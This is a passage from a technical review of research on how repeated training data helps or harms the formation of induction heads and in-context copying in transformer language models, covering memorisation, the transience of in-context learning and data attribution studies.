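Hernandez and colleagues could still identify an apparent induction head in the damaged model. It might have been contributing less, or other heads might have been outweighing it. To test these explanations, they gave both two-layer models two copies of the paragraph and compared the heads using logit attribution, which measures how much each head directly raises or lowers the logit of a token. They found no clear evidence for either explanation and concluded that "both effects happen weakly".

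This result counts against complete replacement, at least in the model examined. It doesn't show where the fault lies, because logit attribution through the direct path doesn't measure how the previous-token head in the layer below affects the induction head. If the previous-token head were damaged, the induction head would attend to the wrong positions and contribute less, even if its own weights were intact.

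A later experiment shows more precisely how memorising can displace an induction head. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network could predict the next state in two ways. It could use what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does, or it could identify which chain had produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, stored in its weights.

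In both solutions, the first layer attended to the previous state. When the network used the context, the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but when the network relied on memory, the second layer's attention stayed spread over the whole sequence. The memorising network therefore had only the first half of the induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues confirmed the circuits by cutting individual connections and measuring how the predictions changed.

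If something similar happened in Hernandez and colleagues' models, prefix-matching scores would fall while previous-token heads remained. That would be easy to check, but they report no scores for previous-token heads. Gibson and colleagues' task is also quite different, because every training sequence came from a chain that the network could in principle memorise, whereas the language models in the main experiments saw mostly new text alongside the repeated subset.

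Their results also suggest that the speed of memorisation and the network's capacity can both matter. Below a first threshold in the number of chains, the network memorised them before it could form an induction head. Above that threshold, it formed the head first. Above a second, higher threshold, it seemed unable to encode and retrieve all the chains reliably, so the head remained. The behaviour between the two thresholds is part of the question of whether copying fades in long training.

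### Does memorised text stop teaching the model to copy?

Another explanation is that once a model has memorised a text, further training on it does little to strengthen copying. Training changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss gradient on that token's logit has size 1 − *p*. A passage in which every *p* is 0.99 therefore changes the weights very little, even if an induction head could have predicted it just as well.

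Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, worked out this effect in a toy model. The input is a list of N items with labels, followed by one of those items without its label. An attention head can find the item in the list and copy its label, or an MLP can recall the label from the weights. If β measures how sharply the head attends to the matching item and *w* how strongly it writes the label, then early in training

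d*w*/d*t* = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂*w*)

dβ/d*t* = (c₁/N) *w*e^β

Here c₂ is a number between 0 and 1, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. Before the MLP has learned anything, c₁ is one half. Once it recalls labels with 99% confidence, c₁ is 0.01, and the head learns 50 times more slowly. If the MLP memorises every label before the head has learned to copy, the head never learns.

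Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer transformer memorised when trained on fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs and learned to use the context when trained on many more. The MLP had enough capacity to memorise every dataset in the range they tested, so the outcome depended on which mechanism learned faster. They do not rule out that capacity matters in other settings.

Nobody has tested this explanation on language models with a repeated subset, and arithmetic suggests that it isn't enough. The repeated subset is a random sample, so it should contain about the same proportion of copyable tokens as the rest. If it supplies 3% of the training tokens, memorising it removes only about 3% of the training signal for copying. That loss alone seems too small to cut effective size on the copying test by up to a factor of three. Even with 50% repeats, a model sees 50 billion tokens of unique text, whereas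 Olsson and colleagues' models had formed their induction heads by about 5 billion tokens.

The timing also complicates the explanation based on lost signal. If induction heads formed at the usual point in a run of 100 billion tokens, the model would have trained on a subset with a repeat count of 100 only about five times by then, and probably would not have memorised it yet. In that case the heads formed first and deteriorated later, and the explanation would have to include a reason why the unique text did not maintain them. Hernandez and colleagues do not report prefix-matching scores over the course of training, so we don't know whether the heads deteriorated or never formed properly.

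### What the experiments establish about cause

Hernandez and colleagues chose how much text to repeat and compared the results with controls, so we can be fairly confident that repetition caused both the worse copying and the lower prefix-matching scores. The evidence for the steps in between is much weaker. They say that overfitting "co-occurs" with the damage to induction heads, and they call the link a possible mechanism.

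Several explanations fit this evidence. Memorising may damage the induction heads and so weaken copying. Alternatively, repetition may disrupt communication between layers more generally, causing both scores to fall. Damage to the heads may also be only part of the problem, since one-layer models, which have no induction heads, lost copying ability too.

Hernandez and colleagues take the joint decline as further evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. It supports that view only modestly, because a common cause would produce the same decline. They did not remove induction heads from the damaged models and the controls to see whether the gap in copying closed, or restore a damaged head to see whether copying recovered. They leave it to future work to measure how many parameters store memorised text and whether that text competes with the heads for space.

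## Does copying from context fade when training goes on for long?

In small artificial tasks, a transformer can learn to copy answers from its context and then lose that ability with further training, even though its training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this the transience of in-context learning. It is much less certain whether the same thing happened to Hernandez and colleagues' models, because the two situations differ in several ways.

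### A task with two solutions

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used images of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Their standard training set had 20 images of each of 1,600 characters, and each character had a fixed numerical label. An input was eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character as a distraction.

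A model can find the query's character in the context and copy its label, much as an induction head would. It can also learn all 1,600 labels by heart and ignore the context. The researchers used separate tests to tell which of these a model was doing:

- To test in-context learning, they showed four images each of two characters and relabelled the characters 0 and 1 at random. Stored labels are useless here, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.
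- To test in-weights learning, they left the query's character out of the context and asked for its usual label. There is nothing to copy, and a guess among 1,600 labels is right 0.06% of the time.

A model can combine information from the context with stored knowledge in a single prediction. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2025) describe a two-layer transformer that adds a score from the context to the logarithm of a stored probability.

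Whole sequences almost never recurred in Singh and colleagues' training, because there are about 1.9 × 10²⁷ possible sequences and even the longest runs used only 1.6 billion. (The paper gives 640 million, but 50 million steps with 32 sequences each make 1.6 billion.) The repetition across samples was of small items, individual images, rather than whole documents. Each sequence had nine images from a total of 32,000, so each image appeared about 450,000 times in the longest runs.

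### The rise and fall of in-context answers

Stephanie Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that this kind of data strongly promotes in-context learning, but they stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. In-context accuracy peaked after step 500,000 and then declined, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose and the training loss kept falling.

The decline is surprising because copying alone is enough to solve the training task. Singh and colleagues suggest that it happens because attention is soft. A head's attention weights are never exactly zero, so a head that copies the right label also picks up a little of the wrong ones. A stored label doesn't have this problem. Even this small interference matters in training, because raising the probability of the correct label from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by 0.009 nats, although accuracy stays the same.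 Singh and colleagues left this explanation for later work to test.

The decline occurred at every model depth they tried. With more characters, in-context accuracy peaked higher and fell more slowly. More images per character also raised the peak, but made the fall steeper. With the total fixed at 256,000 images, 12,800 characters with 20 images each sustained in-context learning better than 1,600 characters with 160 each. The researchers suggest this is because each character comes up less often when there are more of them. They also replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In-context learning did not always emerge, but whenever it did, it later faded.

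How a model reaches its depth may matter more than the depth itself. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary 12-layer model with models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same layers repeatedly. On a similar Omniglot task, both alternatives kept higher in-context accuracy than the ordinary model over the same training period, but had lower in-weights accuracy.

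Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain networks went through a similar change when the number of chains was between their two thresholds. The induction head formed first, and memory later replaced it.

### Regularisation and competition for space

As Singh and colleagues strengthened L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and is closely related to weight decay, the decline in in-context accuracy slowed and then disappeared, at least within the training time they tested. In-weights accuracy rose and then fell instead. When they raised the penalty coefficient above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again and the models learned almost nothing in their weights.

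This remedy would harm a language model, which needs to store a lot of knowledge. Singh and colleagues found that the only effective way to keep both abilities in one model was to stop training at the right time.

They also applied the penalty to one part of the model at a time. Penalizing the MLPs or the network that processed the images slowed the loss of in-context learning, but penalizing the attention layers did not. This fits the common view that MLPs hold much of a transformer's stored knowledge.

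Copying peaked higher and faded more slowly in wider models, which have more numbers in the vector at each position. To find out why, the researchers trained some models on data that required copying and others on data that required stored labels. Extra width consistently helped the models that needed stored labels, but not those that had to copy. The researchers concluded that width probably protects copying by reducing competition for space in these vectors. This evidence is indirect, since they did not identify the competing circuits.

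### Unfamiliar tokens in language models

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found that a narrower ability declines much faster in real language models. They call it structural in-context learning, because the answer must come from the structure of the sentence and not from anything stored about the word. For example, a reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before.

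Researchers studied the MultiBERTs, a set of models that repeat the training of BERT, an older Google language model that fills in hidden words. At successive stages of training, they fitted a probe, a small classifier, to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal vectors. They then took sentences such as "the dog is happy" and replaced the embeddings of the noun and the adjective with random vectors, so the probe could succeed only if the model used the context. The probe's accuracy on these sentences peaked early in training and fell to chance by the end. When the researchers swapped real words, as in "the happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified each word by its identity instead of its position as training went on. They report a similar loss of this ability to use context for unfamiliar words, called structural in-context learning, in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the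 next token as most current language models do.

The probe results have two possible explanations, because Anand and colleagues fitted their probes on real words. The model may have stopped recording what a word's position implies. Or the model may still record this, but the probe may have come to rely on what the embeddings of real words reveal about their part of speech. Fitting another probe on random vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

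The result also doesn't imply that induction heads disappear from language models. The prefix-matching test uses tokens with trained embeddings, whereas Anand and colleagues used embeddings that had never been trained. A model could therefore fail their test and still copy familiar tokens well.

Resetting all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 steps preserved the ability in a small artificial version of the task. Since the model kept losing what it had stored about individual tokens, it had to learn a method that worked without that information. Its accuracy on unseen tokens became nearly perfect, but it could no longer keep useful knowledge in its embeddings.

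Resetting the embeddings only in the first part of training avoided this drawback. When some tokens were far more common than others in the data, the resulting models used their weights for common tokens and the context for rare ones. L2 regularisation did not preserve the ability to handle unseen tokens.

Anand and colleagues did not train a BERT model with resets, so it isn't clear how well the method would work at that scale. In their largest-scale test, they used a related method to fine-tune GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps. They replaced about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings at each step and restored the original embedding matrix afterwards. The model became much better at simple syllogisms that contained an unseen token, while ordinary fine-tuning did not produce a similar improvement.

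### Two strategies that share a circuit

A model that has stopped copying from its context may still depend on that context. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on a reduced version of the image task, with two labelled images and a query.

Suppose character X always has label 24 in training and character Y always has label 25. Singh and colleagues swap the labels in the context, so that X appears with 25 and Y with 24, and then ask for X's label. A model that copies from the context answers 25, and partway through training their model mostly did so. By the end it answered 24. When the correct label was missing from the context, the model did barely better than chance. It had stored which label belonged to X, but could only use this knowledge to choose between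 the labels in the context. They call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

The switch needed surprisingly little change to the circuit:

1. At first, the two layers form an ordinary induction circuit. Because the first layer attends to the previous position, the position of each label also holds information about the image before it, and the second layer copies the label whose image matches the query.
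2. Later, the heads in the first layer attend to their own position, so the position of a label holds information only about the label. The researchers believe that the first layer turns this into a typical representation of the character that goes with the label, although they could not verify it directly.
3. The second layer continues to compare the query with what it finds at each label and to copy the best match. The match now depends on what the model has stored about the label, and the image beside it no longer matters.

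Transplanting layers between different stages of training supports this account and shows that the switch takes place in the first layer. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the model, the model's behaviour hardly changed, even at stages when it was still copying from the context. This did not hold at the very start of training, before the circuit had formed. When they fixed the first layer at some stage, the behaviour stayed as it was at that stage.

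The shared second layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if training eventually replaces it. When Singh and colleagues assigned new labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the model learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a model that had completed ordinary training. They even succeeded with second layers from models whose training data had never allowed copying from matching images, provided they took those layers after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. They call this relationship "coopetition" because the two strategies cooperate in the second layer and compete in the first.

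They capture this in a simple mathematical model that learns four vectors by minimising

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + λ‖a⊗d‖²

*a* stands for the first-layer part of copying, *d* for the first-layer part of the stored strategy, and *b* and *c* for the parts they share. Stars mark the correct values. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are in place. The constant μ is a small error that copying can't remove, and λ penalises having both *a* and *d*.

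In the simulation, *a* has 20 entries and *d* has 160, so *a* is faster to learn and copying develops first. As *d* catches up, the penalty pushes *a* back to zero. If μ is zero, copying has no lasting disadvantage, so it persists.

In the original task, the query and the matching image are usually different drawings of the same character, so the match is inexact. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a larger 12-layer model with MLPs.

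Repeated text resembles this last case. When "Dursley" comes up a second time, its tokens are the same as before, so an induction head can match them exactly. If the explanation carries over to language, ordinary copying should last much longer than the matching of handwritten characters.

Researchers looking for this switch in a language model would need to measure previous-token heads as well as prefix matching. The first layer of Singh and colleagues' model stopped attending to the previous position, but Gibson and colleagues' memorising networks kept that part of the circuit. Prefix-matching scores would fall in both cases.

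### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the switch without referring to particular circuits. In one of the paper's three tasks, a model sees balls drawn from one of D urns and has to predict the colour of the next ball. Each urn has its own mix of, for example, eight colours.

The model can memorise the D mixes, work out which urn the balls come from, and use the stored proportions. It can also count the colours so far. If four of the first ten balls are red, the counting rule gives a probability of (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or 28%, that the next ball is red. Counting works equally well for urns the model has never seen. Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns but is more complex, because the model has to store every mix.

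Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a gradual weighing of the two solutions. In their account, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the loss is with memorising, and ΔK is a measure of how much more complex memorising is. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each solution needs. The constants α and γ, and a third that sets the scale of ΔK, come from fitting the formula to the models' predictions. The model's output is then a weighted average of the two solutions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising.

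Early in training N is small, ΔK dominates, and the model behaves as if it were counting. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, and memorising takes over at

N\* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK would make the switch take four times as long. Adding urns makes memorising more complex and reduces its advantage, so the time to the switch should grow faster than the number of urns. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in their models. This pattern also fits the finding that in-context learning lasts longer when there are more characters. With enough urns, the two solutions make almost the same predictions and the switch might never happen.

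The formula fits very well given that it has only three free constants. Across the three tasks, the correlation between the predicted weight on memorising and the models' measured behaviour was 0.98 or 0.99. But the formula assumes that only two solutions matter, and it doesn't explain how a transformer weighs them. In the runs with the most urns, the models also moved towards memorising more slowly than predicted.

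Models with wider MLPs also memorised more, which Wurgaft and colleagues' formula represents as a smaller penalty for complexity. This is compatible with the 2023 finding that wider vectors slow the loss of in-context learning, because a wider MLP mainly adds room for storage, while wider vectors give both strategies more room.

The urn task gives the most important result for copying because it shows that the switch from a general rule to stored content is not specific to induction heads. Wurgaft and colleagues used a one-layer transformer for this task, and the switch occurred even though no induction head formed. The shared circuit in the image task is one way the switch can happen.

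### Is overfitting to repeated text the same process?

In both cases, items recur in training and the model comes to rely less on a general rule and more on stored content. Regularisation helps in both, but it limits many kinds of memorisation, so this is weak evidence of a common cause.

One clear difference is the loss on new data. Almost every sequence in the image task is new, so the training loss also measures performance on new sequences of the same kind. That loss keeps falling while in-context learning disappears, and only special tests with changed labels reveal the disappearance. Hernandez and colleagues' models, in contrast, became worse at predicting new text. A developer who tracked only test loss could notice the harm from repeated text, but would miss the disappearance of in-context learning in the image task.

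The two settings also differ in how useful copying is. Once a model in the image task has learned every label, it can answer all its training questions without copying. In Hernandez and colleagues' main experiments, 90% of the training tokens came from text that appeared only once in training, and copying remained useful on that text.

The closest comparison in the 2023 study is a set of runs in which some characters were much more common than others. When a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, in-context learning appeared much later and then declined slowly. When it was inversely proportional to the square of the rank, in-context learning never appeared. Having many rare items therefore seems to sustain copying. If this also holds for text, the unique 90% should have protected the induction heads, so transience is a less convincing explanation for the damage.

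Transience also doesn't explain the recovery that Hernandez and colleagues found at very high repeat counts. In the image task, in-context learning faded faster when there were fewer characters and each recurred more often. But Hernandez and colleagues shrank the repeated subset while keeping the share of unique text constant, whereas using fewer characters made the whole image dataset more repetitive. An image experiment with a fixed share of characters that appear only once might also show a recovery.

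There is little sign that ordinary language models lose the ability to copy familiar text. In 2023, Singh and colleagues noted that nobody had documented transience in large language models, and suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of natural language might delay it. The in-context learning score also stayed steady in Olsson and colleagues' models, which suggests that the ability lasts. However, they consider the evidence that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning stronger for the moment the heads form than for the end of training.

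The work on transience therefore makes it plausible that Hernandez and colleagues' models formed good induction heads and then lost them, but it can't show that they did.

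## When does repetition help induction heads form?

Repetition helps induction heads form when it occurs within a context. An induction head lowers the loss only where a token recurs and is followed by the same continuation as before, so training on text without such repeats does not favor forming one. Repetition across training examples can also make the heads form sooner, but the benefit is temporary and the repetition risks overfitting.

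Aoyama and colleagues tested whether induction heads need in-context repetition to form, using text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cut the text into chunks the length of the model's context and varied the proportion of chunks in which some pair of neighbouring tokens occurred twice. When more chunks contained a repeated pair, prefix-matching scores rose more steeply and ended higher. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed in a billion tokens of training. The proportion had no clear effect on when the scores began to rise. That timing depended on how much text the model processed in each update.

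### Predicting when the heads appear

If each update of the weights uses S sequences of C tokens, Aoyama and colleagues' formula for the start of the rise is

updates = 574,000 / (S^0.37 · C^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size S reduces the number of updates by 23%, but each update then uses twice as much text, so the model needs 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length C reduces the number of updates by 35% and raises the number of tokens needed by 30%.

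The correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Part of this close fit is automatic, because both numbers contain S · C as a factor and that factor varied about 4,000-fold. Model size made no significant difference. The researchers trained models of up to 350 million parameters and used public Pythia models for the larger sizes.

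Induction heads never formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, probably because such short stretches of text rarely repeat a pair of tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a fixed total of a billion training tokens, the final loss on held-out text was lowest at a batch size of 64. Models trained with larger batches formed induction heads after fewer updates but had a higher final loss.

### How often and how reliably pairs recur

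The number of repeated pairs is not enough to predict whether induction heads will form. Aoyama and colleagues separate two properties of the text. Suppose the pair A B has already occurred in the context:

- Frequency is the share of all tokens that are a later A.
- Reliability is the share of those cases in which B follows again.

They generated artificial text from the pair statistics of Common Crawl, set both properties to chosen values, and trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens. The boundary between models with and without induction heads was approximately

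reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

Along this curve, the fitted formula predicts a prefix-matching score of 0.5 for the model's best head. The required reliability is about 20% at a frequency of 50%, 37% at a frequency of 10%, and 89% at a frequency of 1%. The curve slightly overestimates the required reliability in places. For example, at a frequency of 10%, heads formed with a reliability of 30%.

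Reliability matters more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads formed on text with 10% frequency and 90% reliability but not on text with 90% frequency and 10% reliability, even though 9% of the tokens complete a repeated pair in both. This is probably because a head that copies B in the second text is wrong nine times out of ten.

Other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary. Aoyama and colleagues compared several artificial languages at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%. Induction heads formed only in a language where each token depended on the previous token, a few tokens were very common, and tokens fell into groups with similar uses, like parts of speech. Well above the boundary, the groups and the skewed frequencies made no difference.

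### Why attention learns slowly at first

Even when the text repeats enough, a model trains for some time with little sign of an induction head. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain this delay with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. In their single-location regression, the input is a sequence of T random vectors with d entries each, and the correct output depends only on the last one:

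y\* = W\* x_T

The matrix W\* is the same for every sequence. A model must learn which position matters and what to do with the vector it finds there. The researchers use a stripped-down attention layer,

y = W Σ_t α_t x_t

where W is a learned matrix and the attention weights α_t come from one learned score per position.

At the start, every position gets the same attention, 1/T. The relevant vector is therefore a small part of what W receives, and W learns slowly. The attention weights can't improve at all at first, because W starts at zero and the output is then zero wherever the layer attends. Let *w* measure how far W has moved towards W\*, and let Δa be the lead of the last position's score over the others. Near the start of training,

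d*w*/d*t* = (1 + Δa) / (T√d)

dΔa/d*t* = *w* / (T√d)

So *w* grows first, and Δa starts growing only after that. Each then speeds up the other's growth, which produces a long plateau in the loss followed by a sudden drop.

If the relevant vector occurs B times in the sequence, it receives B times as much attention from the start, and both rates are B times as high. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is then

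(T√d / 2B) · ln(2εT√d / B)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d/B. In simulations, the fitted exponents were 0.99 for T, 0.49 for d and −0.99 for B, close to the predicted 1, ½ and −1.

The stripped-down layer can learn only fixed positions, so Zucchet and colleagues always put the repeats in the same places and kept them there during testing. They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a version of the task in which the relevant positions changed from sequence to sequence and an extra input marked them. The plateau remained, and doubling the number of repeats shortened it by about 43%, compared with 50% in the theory.

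### A temporary gain from repetition across examples

Cross-sample repetition can shorten the plateau too. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the last vector with one particular vector in a randomly chosen share *p* of the training sequences. The length of the plateau became proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With 64 entries per vector, a share of 50% shortens the plateau to about a quarter of its length. A share of 10% shortens it by only about a fifth, and a share of 1% has almost no effect.

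Because the special vector occurs so often, W soon handles it correctly, which is enough for attention to start moving to the right position. Better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors, so the model leaves the plateau sooner even on test sequences that never contain the special vector.

Zucchet and colleagues call this advantage temporary because only the remaining sequences train W on the other vectors. A model trained on varied data leaves the plateau later but eventually overtakes the model trained with repeats. In the simple linear task, both approach the same solution. More realistic models can also overfit the repeated examples, and the researchers cite Hernandez and colleagues' results in language models as an example. Repeating a subset is not always harmful, however, and they also cite work by Charton and Kempe in which it greatly sped up the learning of arithmetic.

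### Repetition in a task that needs an induction head

Zucchet and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers on associative recall, which a model can solve with an induction head. A sequence might contain the pairs Y I, A X, U R, Z Y and C A, followed by the query Z, and the correct answer is Y. The pairings are new in every sequence, so there are no fixed answers to memorise.

Longer lists delayed the induction head. The number of steps needed to reach 5% accuracy grew as the number of pairs to the power of 2.25 and the vocabulary size to the power of 0.79. Doubling the list therefore made learning take nearly five times as long, and doubling the vocabulary made it take 1.7 times as long. Muşat and colleagues similarly proved that, in their own minimal recall task, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length.

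Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, found that induction heads appeared after fewer updates when the context was longer. They point out that a longer natural text contains more repeated pairs and distractions, while in the recall task the extra pairs are all distractions. Their models also processed more tokens in each update when the context was longer.

Zucchet and colleagues added repetition to the recall task in two ways. In-context repetition, where the query's pair appears several times in the list, made the ability to recall emerge up to four times sooner. Cross-sample repetition, where two chosen tokens are the query more often than the rest, made it emerge up to twice as soon. They measured both speedups on test sequences without repetition.

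Larger amounts of repetition led to overfitting. If the query's pair appears two or more times in a list, the most frequent label is the right answer, so a model can learn to pick that label without matching the query to an earlier item. This shortcut fails when every pair appears only once. On test sequences of this kind, the models trained with the most repetition improved only late in training.

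### Which training examples build an induction head?

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the sources of induction heads in real training text. (This is a different team from the one that tested altered training text.) They trained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and traced a head to individual examples as follows:

1. They chose a head with a high prefix-matching score and found the stretch of training in which the score rose fastest.
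2. They measured how much the head directly raised the logit of the correct token on repeated random tokens. Call this quantity *f*.
3. For every training example *z* in that stretch, they estimated how much *f* would change if *z* counted slightly more in training:

influence(*z*) = −∇*f* · H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L(*z*) is the loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The researchers used gradients only for the head's own weights, which makes the calculation feasible but leaves out indirect effects through other heads. For the smallest model, they scored about a million examples.

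The most influential examples were highly repetitive. They included XML files with recurring tags, program code, LaTeX, database rows, and nonsense such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence.

Estimates of this kind can be wrong, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining the models. The heads formed later or more weakly when the retraining ignored gradients from the most influential examples, which were at most about a tenth of those in the stretch. When they inserted second copies of such examples, the heads formed sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random examples had no such effect.

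The final scores were similar either way, so these examples mainly affect how quickly a head forms. No single batch seems to trigger the head's formation. Influential examples from early and late in the stretch worked equally well when the researchers swapped them in, and the head's score still rose when they ignored a random 95% of the examples.

The in-context learning score rose and fell with the head's score. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that other factors may be involved. For example, repetitive text may also train other mechanisms that use the context.

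Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler probe that measured only whether the head attended to the right token. The examples it selected did less to speed up the head's formation, probably because this measure misses examples that train the weights that write the token. A control set with the same repeated pairs and triples, also matched for entropy and type of source, helped less than the selected examples, so repeated pairs alone don't explain the effect either. Chen and colleagues do not identify the missing property. Reliability is one possibility, given Aoyama and colleagues' results.

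Individual heads' scores should be interpreted with some caution in the larger models. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads' scores rose, so induction had partly moved to different heads. In the smallest model, scores changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction.

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that heads start to form after about 390 updates in Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the main rise came between 1,200 and 2,000 updates. Model size may therefore affect the timing below 50 million parameters, the smallest size in their tests.

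### Artificial examples

Chen and colleagues also used their findings to make new training data. A language model extracted about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model and wrote programs to generate text from those patterns. Adding this text raised the head's score at the end of the stretch by 10–16% at all four model sizes. The largest model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558, but only to 0.521 when the patterns came from its own influential examples.

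With up to 50,000 added examples, the artificial text worked better than influential natural text, but with 100,000 the natural text worked better. The researchers suspect that the programs produced too little variety, though they did not test this by adding more patterns. In a separate check on general performance, adding influential examples did not noticeably change the loss on encyclopaedia text or the recall of facts.

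### Repeated sentences in ordinary text

Some models need more training on copying than ordinary text provides. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied linear attention, which compresses all previous tokens into a fixed-size store instead of keeping a separate key and value for each one. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages.

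Only 1.7% of the tokens in this kind of text completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the context. This share is far below Şahin and colleagues' figure because it excludes common pairs, which a model can often predict from its weights. On these tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12–0.22 nats higher than that of a model with ordinary attention, while on other tokens the losses were nearly equal.

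Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested copying on natural passages of 2,048 tokens, giving the models the correct preceding tokens at every step. The ordinary model predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly, and DeltaNet, a linear model, predicted 56%. On passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet predicted about 50% correctly, roughly the same as when it had not seen the passage.

After further training on copying alone, DeltaNet copied 4,096-token passages with 99.8% accuracy, so the size of its store had not been what limited it. But its accuracy on text it had not seen earlier in the context fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Learning to copy had weakened the model's other ways of predicting text, which is nearly the opposite of the damage that repeated subsets cause.

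Mixing repetition into ordinary text had much smaller drawbacks. During the last 20% of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto copied some sentences to a later place in the same context, at a rate of 10%. The copied passages averaged 64 tokens and raised the share of rare completions from 1.7% to 2.86%. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 10.9 percentage points across the linear models. In a test on one of these models, repeating sentences worked better than appending a second copy of the whole text.

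They also gave extra weight in the loss to tokens that the model predicted much better with a long context than with a short one. Combining the two methods raised extraction accuracy by 18.5 points, but also raised perplexity on two standard test collections by 2.0 on average. Using both methods throughout training, instead of only at the end, improved recall further with about the same increase in perplexity. This suggests that perplexity rises mainly because of the change in what the model trains on, and less because of the loss of fresh text.

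These results are only indirect evidence about induction heads, because Lindqvist and Orvieto measured recall and copying without looking for particular heads. They do report that a model with ordinary attention also benefited from the added training.

### Why does a repeated subset do harm?

The experiments with helpful repetition differ from Hernandez and colleagues' in what recurs, where it recurs and how often:

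| Study | What recurs | Where | How often | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Pairs of tokens | Within a context | Varied | Heads form if pairs recur often and reliably enough |
| Zucchet and colleagues, recall task | Two query tokens, with new answers each time | Across examples | Varied | Ability emerges up to twice as soon |
| Chen and colleagues | Highly repetitive files | Within each file and across training | Each added file twice in training | Heads form sooner |
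| Lindqvist and Orvieto | Sentences | Within a context | Usually twice | Better recall |
| Hernandez and colleagues | Random documents | Across training | Worst at about 100 times for 800 million parameters | Copying and prefix matching get worse |

The most important difference is probably whether a model can memorise the answer. In the recall task, a familiar query has a new answer in every sequence, so the model has to find it in the context. Copying also helps a model predict a sentence that occurs twice in one context and nowhere else in training. But a document that recurs across training always continues the same way, so a model can memorise it instead of copying from the context.

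The share of repeated text alone can't explain the difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto used a repetition rate of 10%, and repeats also made up 10% of the tokens in Hernandez and colleagues' main experiments, yet the effects on copying were opposite. The comparison is loose because the models had different kinds of attention and the researchers used different tests.

Frequency and reliability can't explain it either, because the repeated subset was a random sample of the same text. Induction heads should have formed in those models according to Aoyama and colleagues' boundary, but it describes models trained on their text only once and doesn't account for memorisation.

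The number of repeats also matters. Chen and colleagues added only one extra copy of each selected file, far too little repetition for the model to memorise most of the text. By the time induction heads normally form, even a heavily repeated subset has recurred only a few times, so repetition might help a little at that stage and damage the heads later. This would fit the temporary gain in Zucchet and colleagues' regression task.

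Experiments directly support some parts of this account. Repetition within a context makes induction heads form faster or more strongly in both artificial tasks and natural text, and repetition across samples speeds up recall in a small artificial task. Hernandez and colleagues' controls show that a heavily repeated subset harms copying. The proposed link between these results is that repetition becomes harmful once a model can answer from memory, but this hasn't been tested in language models. The suggested timing is also untested, because nobody has restricted a repeated subset to the period before or after the heads form.

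## Is copying a form of generalisation independent of content?

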